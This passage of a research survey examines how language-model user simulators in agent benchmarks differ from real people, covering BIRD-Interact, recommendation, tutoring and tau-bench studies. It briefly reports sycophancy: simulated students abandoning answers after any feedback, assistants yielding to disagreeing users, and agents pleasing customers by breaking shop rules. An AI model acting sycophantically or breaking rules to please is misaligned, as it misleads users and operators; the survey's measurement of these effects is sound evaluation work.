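Some simulators need the solution to answer reasonable questions. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the simulator keep the solution but restricts how the simulator can use it. Agents in the benchmark write SQL database queries from deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a request might ask for all customers and their orders without specifying whether to include customers who have no orders. The benchmark links each ambiguity to the part of the correct query that resolves it.

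A language model first sorts each of the agent's questions into one of three types:

- If the question concerns a listed ambiguity, the simulator answers from the linked piece of SQL.
- If it is reasonable but not on the list, such as a question about sorting, the simulator finds the relevant part of the correct query in a syntax tree, a diagram of the query's structure, and answers from that.
- If it asks for the solution, the database's structure or step-by-step guidance, the simulator refuses.

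A second step then writes the reply. To test the method, annotators wrote 2,100 questions of these three types, and language models judged the replies. The table shows how often the simulator failed on questions that it should have refused:

| Model playing the user | Single prompt | Three types of reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 4.6% |

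Huo and colleagues highlight a fall from 67.4% to 2.7%. Those figures come from different models, but the drop is large for every model. Accuracy on legitimate questions also rose, from about 88–92% to 94–95%, so the restriction didn't make the simulator less helpful.

These rates come from questions written to make the simulator fail, and agents in the benchmark may rarely ask such questions. But a single leak could still help an agent a lot. In a sample of 50 failed episodes, more than 80% of the errors came from ambiguities the agent hadn't fully resolved, and a leaked query would resolve all of them at once.

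The researchers also had human experts play the user for seven agents on 100 tasks. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the agents' success rates correlated with those from the human sessions at 0.84 under the new method and 0.61 with a single prompt. The higher correlation is encouraging, but with only seven agents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### One accepted answer

A simulated user that keeps the answer secret can still reject good alternatives to it. This is easiest to see in conversational recommendation, where a system suggests films or products through chat. *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (2023) built its simulated user's persona from the items that counted as correct. A simulated user set up to want *Inception* may reject every other clever thriller, even though a person who asked for a clever thriller would probably be happy with several.

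Later designs withhold the title. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (2025) describes a simulator that works only from the target's attributes until the recommendation succeeds. *Interplay* (Ramos, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains separate models to play the user and the recommender. Its simulated user gets a summary of a person's tastes, three films the person has reviewed, and a list of qualities taken from a review of the target film. It can end the conversation by accepting any film that seems to fit.

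To test it, the researchers replayed 2,069 recorded conversations and let the simulated user accept or reject each suggestion:

| Simulated user | Accepts the target | Accepts another film first | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 92.7% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Trained Qwen 8B | 95.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 36.2% | 0.3% | 63.5% |
| Prompted Qwen 32B | 77.7% | 1.0% | 21.3% |

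The trained users can evidently recognise the target without its title, but the much larger prompted models often couldn't. Removing the title without replacing it can therefore leave a simulated user unable to recognise the target. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) had already found that simulated users were sometimes incoherent when judging whether a recommendation fitted their own request.

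The test is weak evidence of whether the trained users accept suitable alternatives. They accepted a film other than the target in only 2% to 5% of conversations, but the results don't show how many of the rejected films had the qualities they wanted. The simulated users may have learned to reject anything but the target, because their training conversations came from a dataset in which the target was fixed in advance. A better test would offer films that people had already judged to fit the description and count how often the simulated user accepted them.

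A simulated user who accepts only the target film could badly distort a recommender's score. The best recommender in the study named the target only about 2% of the time at the point where the original conversation named it, so such a user would have rejected nearly all of its suggestions. Yet those suggestions scored 0.93 for similarity to the target, though Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked this measure against people's preferences.

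Builders can avoid the problem by ensuring there are no valid alternatives. In VitaBench 2.0, the prompt that generates each shop or travel database specifies exactly one product that meets every requirement and at least 30 near misses. The score is then fair, but the benchmark can't test whether an agent would find a good option that nobody had planned for.

### Knowledge from the model's own training

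Withholding a reference works for facts such as a stranger's caffeine tolerance, which the model has no other way to know. It works less well for public knowledge, because the model may have learned the answer in training. The inequality above doesn't apply in that case, since the answer can reach the reply without passing through *K*.

Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, found this problem in simulated web searches. They gave eight models a short description of why someone was searching and asked for the first query that person would type. For a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, one model searched for "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". None of the human searchers had used that term, and a worried friend would more likely learn it from the results.

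About 7% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries looked like this, although human checkers agreed with only about two-thirds of the flagged cases. Telling the models to avoid such terms, with an example, didn't eliminate them. Generating many queries and discarding those with suspect terms removed 99% of the detected cases. The terms had little practical effect, explaining less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results.

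Models also answer too well when they play schoolchildren. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared them with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The pupils in the comparison group averaged 69%, while models told to answer like a typical ten-year-old scored between 96% and 99%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. The gap narrowed when the researchers made the model take a limited number of points from the text and answer from those alone.

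### Students who give up their mistakes too easily

A reading test shows what a simulated pupil knows, but a tutoring benchmark also depends on how the pupil responds to teaching. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 because they always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A good tutor finds that rule and corrects it. If the simulated pupil changes the answer to 57 no matter what the tutor says, the benchmark can't distinguish good tutors from bad ones.

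Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models with three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the actual misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only told the student that the answer was wrong. Their Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

where each *F* is the share of simulated students who switch to the right answer after targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. A student who needs the right explanation would score close to 1. These are results for four of the models on arithmetic problems:

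| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models seem to solve the problem again as soon as anyone tells them they are wrong. The better a model was at finding the answer after generic feedback, the less the content of the feedback mattered. Asking models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

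The low scores are partly due to the setup. The prompt gave each model the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer the misconception. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, several gave reasoning that matched the misconception, then dropped it after any feedback. The ideal is also stricter than real life, since a student told only to try again will sometimes spot the error.

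Training helped much more than prompting. Training on examples of students who changed their minds selectively raised Qwen3 4B's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a second set of maths questions.

### Pushback that follows the facts

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with real people. From WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the study selects points where the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. It then compares the person's real next message with a simulator's. A language model labels each message as pushback if the user doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on their own view.

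The stance gap, *D*, measures whether simulated users respond to disagreement as strongly as real ones do:

$$D = (P_{\text{challenge}} - P_{\text{endorse}})_{\text{simulated}} - (P_{\text{challenge}} - P_{\text{endorse}})_{\text{real}}$$

Each *P* is the share of messages that push back. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so its stance gap was −12 points (95% interval −17 to −8).

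Part of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, about a fifth of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, and these were labeled separately from pushback. A check of 40 such messages, also by a language model, suggested that in roughly half of them the user was insisting on the same point. Counting that half as pushback would reduce the gap to between −5 and −8 points, and counting all the claims of misreading would eliminate it.

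Luna's behaviour becomes easier to understand when the results are split by whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

| Assistant's reply | Real users push back | Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna mostly responded to whether the assistant was right, unlike real users, who cared mostly about whether it agreed with them. In one conversation, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole when seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real person then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same person, objected that the argument was wrong.

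Huang made this split after seeing the main results. The model that judged correctness also belongs to the same family as Luna, so the two may make the same mistakes. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, Luna still pushed back about twice as often against incorrect ones as against correct ones, but so did real users (27% compared with 14%). Luna therefore differs from real users more clearly in endorsements than in challenges.

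Other simulators came closer to people. GPT-6.1 Sol had a stance gap of −4 points, which could be due to chance, though it also followed correctness closely. On a smaller set of 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had gaps of +5 and +8 points. Both responded to the right cue but pushed back far too often, after 50% and 43% of challenges, compared with about 21% for real users.

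Huang also tried a prompt that told Luna to rely only on knowledge the user had displayed and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this brought Luna's response to disagreement close to that of real users. Pushback against incorrect endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but pushback against incorrect challenges barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. With this prompt, Luna corrected fewer of its own character's mistakes but still checked the assistant's facts. The prompt also named the cue the study was measuring, so Luna may simply have been following instructions.

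These simulators had no hidden solution, so their tendency to correct people came from the models themselves. The study doesn't test simulators that have a reference answer, but having one seems unlikely to make them correct people less. The effect matters most in tests of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to give in to a user who disagrees. If the simulated user objects mainly when the assistant is wrong, the test rarely shows whether the assistant would keep a correct answer under pressure.

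### When the real user is an expert

Sometimes the real user knows what a correct result looks like. The maintainer of a software library may have diagnosed a bug before asking an agent to fix it, and will dispute a false claim even if the agent makes it politely. A senior lawyer checking a draft contract, or an engineer whose new program must behave exactly like an old one, is in a similar position. For these tasks, a simulated user that bases its feedback on the facts may be more realistic than one that mostly agrees with the agent.

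This defence works when the person could judge the result without the agent's help. It fails for pupils, patients and most people searching for information, who ask because they don't know the answer. It also fails for shoppers, who know what they like but don't have one particular product in mind.

BIRD-Interact falls in between. Huo and colleagues present database assistants as a way to help "non-technical users", but their simulated user can answer any reasonable question whose answer is in the correct SQL. A sales manager could explain whether to include customers without orders, but might not know which of two similar cost columns to use. The human users in the comparison were experts, so the correlation of 0.84 is better evidence about expert users than about non-technical ones.

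Even an expert reviewer rarely has the finished solution, because someone who had already written the fix wouldn't need to ask for it. A good reviewer would also accept a different fix that worked. To simulate such a reviewer, a benchmark builder could give the model the requirements, the likely pitfalls and the test results, but not the finished code.

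## How do simulated users compare with people on the same tasks?

In 2026, two research teams tested whether simulated users behave like people by having paid participants play the customer in τ-bench. Both teams kept the benchmark's tasks, tools and scoring.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 participants living in the United States cover all 165 tasks three times, with a separate group each time and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. *Lost in Simulation* used only 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, but recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each did four tasks.

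Participants in *Lost in Simulation* worked from much the same instructions as a simulator, but with names and personality traits removed so that nobody would be playing a character. In a variant of the keyboard-and-thermostat exchange, Yusuf Rossi became "User b63" and was no longer described as "detail-oriented". Every task also supplied an opening line with an email address, so nobody had to invent one.

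### How people wrote

Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to count features of the customers' messages. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

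One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, gave the same details in a full sentence and added that, unfortunately, it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three.

Simulated customers also gave more information early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, such as email addresses and order numbers, while people averaged 2.6.

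In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human participant said so, and later just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked the agent for help finding the right trip, and told it to add three bags to the booking on the screen.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern. Their figures for reactions to errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the counts include messages that didn't follow a mistake by the agent. A customer who says "instead" while choosing a lamp could be counted as switching approach.

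The difference in politeness appears in both studies. *Lost in Simulation* found polite wording in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. Its simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often as people did. Average message length differed little, at 13.4 words for the simulator and about 12.5 for US participants. This doesn't contradict the table, because two sets of messages can have the same average length even if only one has many very short messages. The study's scripted opening makes it less useful for comparing early disclosure.

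Simulated users also differ from real users outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found large differences.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). Four of its six parts describe behaviour: communication style, disclosure of information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features. For a feature *m*, such as the share of polite messages, the similarity between the simulator's value *M* and people's value *H* is

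$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

Identical values give 100. GPT-4o's 49.0% for politeness against people's 15.3% gives about 48.

The fifth part is the expected calibration error (ECE), which the researchers adapted from *Lost in Simulation*. It measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulator}} \right|$$

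Here *s* is the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *w* is that level's share of the tasks or conversations. Sorting by difficulty stops errors from cancelling out. If a simulator makes easy tasks ten points too easy and hard tasks ten points too hard, the overall average can still be correct, but the ECE is 0.10.

The sixth part compares ratings of the agent. After each conversation, participants filled in a survey on matters such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again. The simulator answered the same questions, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the two sets of answers. The index is then

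$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{MAE})}{6}$$

where the *D* terms are the four behaviour scores. One group of participants compared with another scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Most of that 16.7-point gap has little to do with whether the agent succeeds. Communication style accounts for about 7 points and survey ratings for about 4, while the calibration error accounts for less than 1. Style includes features such as the use of dashes, which probably make no difference to a customer-service agent.

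Readers can notice a difference between simulated and real users. In a blind test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 16 people read retail conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They judged 80.0% of the real customers to be human, compared with 46.5% of those played by DeepSeek-V3.1 with the standard prompt.

### Success with people and with simulators

GPT-5.2 solved 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and with one it solved 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. Each rate comes from nearly 500 conversations, so chance can't plausibly explain the 14-point difference. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and many simulators gave results closer to those with people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the calibration error was 0.096, so the overall success rate was within ten points of the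 rate with people.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get properly frustrated. But they didn't vary these habits one at a time, and Jain and Sandhu found no consistent link between premature disclosure and success. Agents succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, apparently because those models followed their instructions poorly. A simulator could therefore match people's 63.6% by being too helpful in some conversations and forgetting its goal in others.

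*CUEing User Simulators* reused 483 of the human conversations and found that results varied widely with the model playing the customer. On this subset, GPT-5.2 solved 61% of tasks with human customers. With the standard prompt, it solved 70% when GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer and 40% when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The paper's breakdown implies that the test environment caused most of the failures with Gemini, so the 40% may be a poor measure of how difficult Gemini was as a customer.

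*Lost in Simulation* found its nine-point spread by running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, solved 67.0% of the tasks when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The first three rates are close enough that their order could be due to chance. The rate with Sonnet 4.5 stands out more, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen the tasks in training.

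### Problems with the difficulty levels

*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated users with people on retail tasks that varied in difficulty. To measure difficulty, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each retail task, which gave every task a success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They then picked three tasks from each level.

With US participants, the agent solved 45.2% of the tasks, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time with the simulator. The researchers conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

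Part of this pattern would appear even if people and the simulator were interchangeable. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so five failures don't prove that a task is impossible. When researchers pick tasks because the result was 0%, the next result can only be the same or higher, and when they pick tasks at 100%, it can only be the same or lower.

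By a rough calculation, this effect could account for more than half of the reported calibration error of 15.1 points. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, more runs with the same simulator would average about 14% at the lowest level and 86% at the highest, and the calibration error between the old and new results would be about 9 points. The 39.0% at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, since the same calculation predicts about 57%. However, that level has only three tasks, and a single task that people found confusing could account for much of the difference.

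Selecting the same number of tasks from each level also makes the simulator's average exactly 50%, whichever model plays the customer. The US participants' 45.2% is fairly close to that, so this part of the study provides little evidence of a large overall gap.

A follow-up experiment has the same weakness. The researchers told the simulated customer to be polite only once or twice per conversation, then ran the 18 tasks again. The average success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7% and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the paper presents as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. With only five runs per task, many tasks would have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same. If the true success rates were spread evenly, we would expect about 11 of the 18 to do so.

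Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by defining each task's difficulty as its average success rate across all their simulators. They also compared one group of people with another, which gave a calibration error of 0.081. Some simulators did very well by this standard, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same error although its overall index was only 60.3. The comparison slightly favours the simulators, because each simulator's results average several runs, so they are less noisy than those of one group of people. Even so, a model can write unlike a customer and still give a fair idea of how often the agent will succeed.

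### People playing a part

The human participants were acting out assigned requests, such as returning an air purifier. Like the simulator, they worked from hidden instructions, which they could misread. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulator. It attributed about a quarter of the failures with people to the agent alone, compared with about half of those with the simulator.

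Some of those human mistakes might not occur with real customers. One task asks for the most expensive version of every item but with the shoe size unchanged. A participant who overlooks the shoe size fails the task, but real shoppers know what size they want. Other mistakes, such as misunderstanding the agent's question, could happen to anyone. The published figures don't separate these two kinds of mistakes.

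Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having GPT-5 grade each participant's role-play and discarding conversations that didn't pass. Of 51 conversations that one of the researchers also graded, GPT-5 accepted 36, and the researcher agreed with 34 of those. GPT-5 rejected six that the researcher would have kept. The filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who were confused or vague in the ways real customers are.

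The filter may help explain why the two studies' failures look so different. *CUEing User Simulators* used a language model to assign blame for the failures in Zhou and colleagues' human conversations, and attributed only 21% of them to the customer. The filter is probably only part of the reason, because the studies also used different agents and different methods of assigning blame.

Role-playing could bias the success rate in either direction. Participants can misread instructions about somebody else's order, which lowers the rate. But they also have no money at stake and are told clearly what they are supposed to want, which may make them easier to serve than real customers.

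### Dialects and countries

The US participants in *Lost in Simulation* were White people who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The agent solved 50.6% of the White participants' tasks and 39.4% of the Black participants' tasks. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

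The cause is unclear because the two groups differ in race as well as dialect, so the study can't separate the effects of language from those of other differences between them. The two groups' messages were similar in length, politeness and number of questions. The clearest difference was how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, which happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

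Among people aged 55 or over, the gap in success grew to almost 19 points. Only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group, compared with about 40 people in the other groups, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The calibration errors were 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The paper takes this to mean that simulated users represent the second group less well, but the gap mostly follows from the groups' success rates. The simulator's average was fixed at 50%, so a group that averages 39.4% must have a calibration error of at least about 10.6 points. The gap still matters because a simulated customer gives a single success rate, which can't match both groups when their rates differ by 11 points.

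Differences between countries were smaller and well within what chance could produce. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent solved 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. In the same age group, the US figures for the two dialects were 49.2% and 41.0%.

Giving the simulator a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, had mixed results. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The researchers sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels each time, so some of these changes may be noise. Huang cites another 2026 study, by Chen, in which simulated customers made real differences between groups look smaller.

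### Happy customers and failed tasks

Simulators generally rated the agent more favorably than people did. Zhou and colleagues closely examined GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average simulator's. On a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than participants did. It also gave the agent a higher overall score and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful. τ-bench doesn't use these ratings, but they would matter in a benchmark where the simulated user grades the agent.

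τ-bench's automatic checks didn't agree well with people either. Participants said that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. In a third of those that it scored as successes, they said that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The link between the two was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

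This doesn't show that the task reward is wrong, because a participant may not notice that the agent sent a refund to the wrong card, especially when the money is imaginary. An agent can also please a customer by breaking the shop's rules. In other cases, the customer is right to be disappointed even though the agent did its job. When participants said that the agent had refused a request because of a policy and explained why, τ-bench gave the agent full reward 81% of the time. Faults that later audits found in this version of the benchmark also cause some of the disagreement. The reward is better evidence that an agent left the company's records correct than that customers liked the service.

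### Do more capable models make more realistic users?

A benchmark builder might expect a better simulation from a better model. Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's index with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and found no reliable link outside the GPT family. These are some of the scores:

| Simulator | USI | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
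| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.1 | 0.123 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 0.339 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.8 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.101 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash but scored 13 points lower. Even the trend among the GPT models comes mainly from GPT-3.5-turbo's low score. The other five, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, scored within 2.3 points of one another.

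Other studies with different measures also suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily a better user simulator. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures of user simulation, and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 1-billion-parameter one on only one. *Back in Style* (2026) found that how researchers wrote a persona strongly affected GPT-5-mini but had little effect on two Gemini models, and concluded that a model's family predicts this effect better than its capability does. On one index of behavioural fidelity, a 9-billion-parameter model from *MIMESIS*, trained specifically to play users, scored 94.0, while the much larger Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6.

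One plausible reason is that developers train assistants to be clear, complete and helpful, which real customers often aren't. A weak model isn't a safe choice either, because capability still helps with following complicated instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo had by far the worst calibration error of the 31.

### Asking for a more realistic customer

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a new prompt. It told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after mistakes. These are some of the results on 50 tasks:

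| Feature | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that switch approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Politeness and early disclosure moved closer to people's levels, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Nearly all of the drop came from a lower score for reactions to errors and an increase in calibration error from 0.18 to 0.29.

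The first of these is partly due to how the index works. It compares values by their ratio, so small changes in rare behaviours lower the score a lot. The drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers similarity on that feature by about 30 points. The increase in dashes from 59% to 73% lowers similarity by only one point, because similarity on that feature was already close to zero. The calibration error is more worrying because it means the agent's results with simulated users moved further from its results with people.

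*CUEing User Simulators* found a similar conflict when it tested personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* that had been optimised to resemble real customers. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the customer, these personas came out as the most natural of the methods tested. But the agent's success rate was 39% with them, much further from the 61% it achieved with people than the 70% it achieved with no persona. Simulators can also match a user's wording more closely without matching their behaviour more closely. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators examples of a user's earlier messages, which made the wording more like the user's for 11 of 12 models but improved the match on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction for only 3 of the 10 with complete results.

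### Would people rank the agents differently?

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites both τ-bench studies to support the claim that changing the simulator can change how agents rank. Neither study tested this, because each had people talk to only one agent.

Zhou and colleagues ran five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index ranked the simulators' resemblance to people in nearly the same order, with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini trading places. No participants talked to Gemini, so the researchers reused the human conversations with GPT-5.2.

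*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares two versions of Gemma-4-31B using both people and simulated customers. One version was trained on conversations with an ordinary simulator, the other on a mixture that included more varied simulated customers. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first version succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. The second also did better with simulated customers who were skeptical, incoherent, impatient or confused, so the ranking was the same with people and simulators. With only about 120 human chats per version, however, the 7-point difference with people could easily be due to chance.

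Huo and colleagues' comparison of seven database agents still comes closest to a full test, though its human users were experts. A similar test for customer service would need people and simulators to attempt the same tasks with each of several agents of similar ability.

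## What happens when users change their minds, stay vague or lose patience?

Even the human participants in the τ-bench studies had fixed goals. A person assigned to return an air purifier couldn't decide halfway through to keep it. Real users can change their minds, leave before the agent has finished, or never work out what they want.

### Corrections in real sessions

Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, analysed about 16,000 sessions in which people worked with AI agents. Half came from their own company's assistant, a quarter from SWE-chat's coding sessions and a quarter from a public collection of computer-use recordings. The user sent more than one message in 75.9% of the sessions, and corrected the agent at least once in 38.7% of those. The researchers also sorted the corrections by subject:

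| Subject of the correction | Messages | Some of the words that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 7,000 | "forgot", "earlier", "again" |
| Wrong approach | 2,100 | "should use", "instead" |
| Wrong format | 1,900 | "json", "table" |
| Ignored instruction | 714 | "didn't follow", "I asked" |
| Made-up content | 316 | "made up", "source?" |

All these figures come from keyword matching. A follow-up message counted as a correction if it contained words such as "error", "fix", "failed" or "try again". "Fix the footer next" would therefore count even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The method would miss "make it blue after all". Any message with "try again" was also counted under lost context because it contains "again", so that category is probably too large. "That's wrong, use the other database instead" would count as a complaint about the agent's approach even if the user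 had originally asked for the first database.

Long sessions make accidental matches likely. Sessions with more than one user message averaged 25.8 of them. If 2% of follow-up messages matched by accident, a session with 25 follow-ups would have a 40% chance of at least one match. Under the published definition, only messages after the first can count as corrections, yet the paper reports corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message. The 38.7% is therefore a rough guide to how often users react to problems, and it doesn't measure how often their goals change.

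*SWE-chat* has better evidence on how often users change their minds. A language model read a summary of each coding session and assigned the user to a type. The most common type was the expert nitpicker, whose goal stays the same. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others, or about 7% overall. Each session gets only one label, so these figures may miss a nitpicker who changed a single requirement. The developers also chose to publish their logs, and other users may behave differently.

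It is harder to count how often users lose patience. Users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and some of the worst-rated sessions ended with an interruption before the agent had produced anything useful. Sessions that users abandoned may be missing from the data. The researchers calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

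### Mood, goals and indecision

These sessions differ from a typical simulation in three ways. Volatility is a change in the user's mood or patience. The user may get angry, wander off the subject or leave early, but still wants the same thing. Shifting intent is a change in the goal itself, as when a traveller decides to spend less. Continuing ambiguity means the agent never gets a definite goal, because the user hasn't decided or never says. A message such as "not that one" could come from a user who is irritated, has a new preference or doesn't know what they want.

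A benchmark with a fixed reference can include an angry user, because anger doesn't change the expected database. But the user's goal has to stay the same, because the reference defines one correct result for the whole episode. If the goal changed, the benchmark would grade the agent on something the user no longer wanted, which is why even SWE-DIVE's Mind Changer had to keep wanting the same bug fixed.

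Once goals can change, the correct result needs a time attached to it. Let $s_t$ be the state of the agent's work at turn *t* and $y_t$ the result the user wants at that turn. The score at turn *t* is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t = y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fixed reference keeps $y_t$ the same at every turn, but when the user's intent shifts, work that was correct at one turn can be wrong at the next.

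### A budget that changes at turn six

Suppose a traveller asks for the shortest flight to Lisbon that costs no more than $500. Flight A takes 9 hours and costs $620, flight B takes 11 hours and costs $480, and flight C takes 15 hours and costs $340. The correct choice is B. At turn six, the traveller says the budget is now $350, so the correct choice becomes C.

| What the agent does | Original reference (B) | Updated reference (C) |
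|---|---|---|
| Books C after turn six | 0 | 1 |
| Books B after turn six | 1 | 0 |
| Books B at turn five and leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| Books B at turn five, then cancels it and books C | 0 | 1 |

When agents are scored against the original reference, an agent that follows the traveller's new goal fails, while one that ignores it can pass. If 7% of the users in a benchmark changed their goals in this way and the references stayed the same, an agent that did everything its users asked would score at most 93%.

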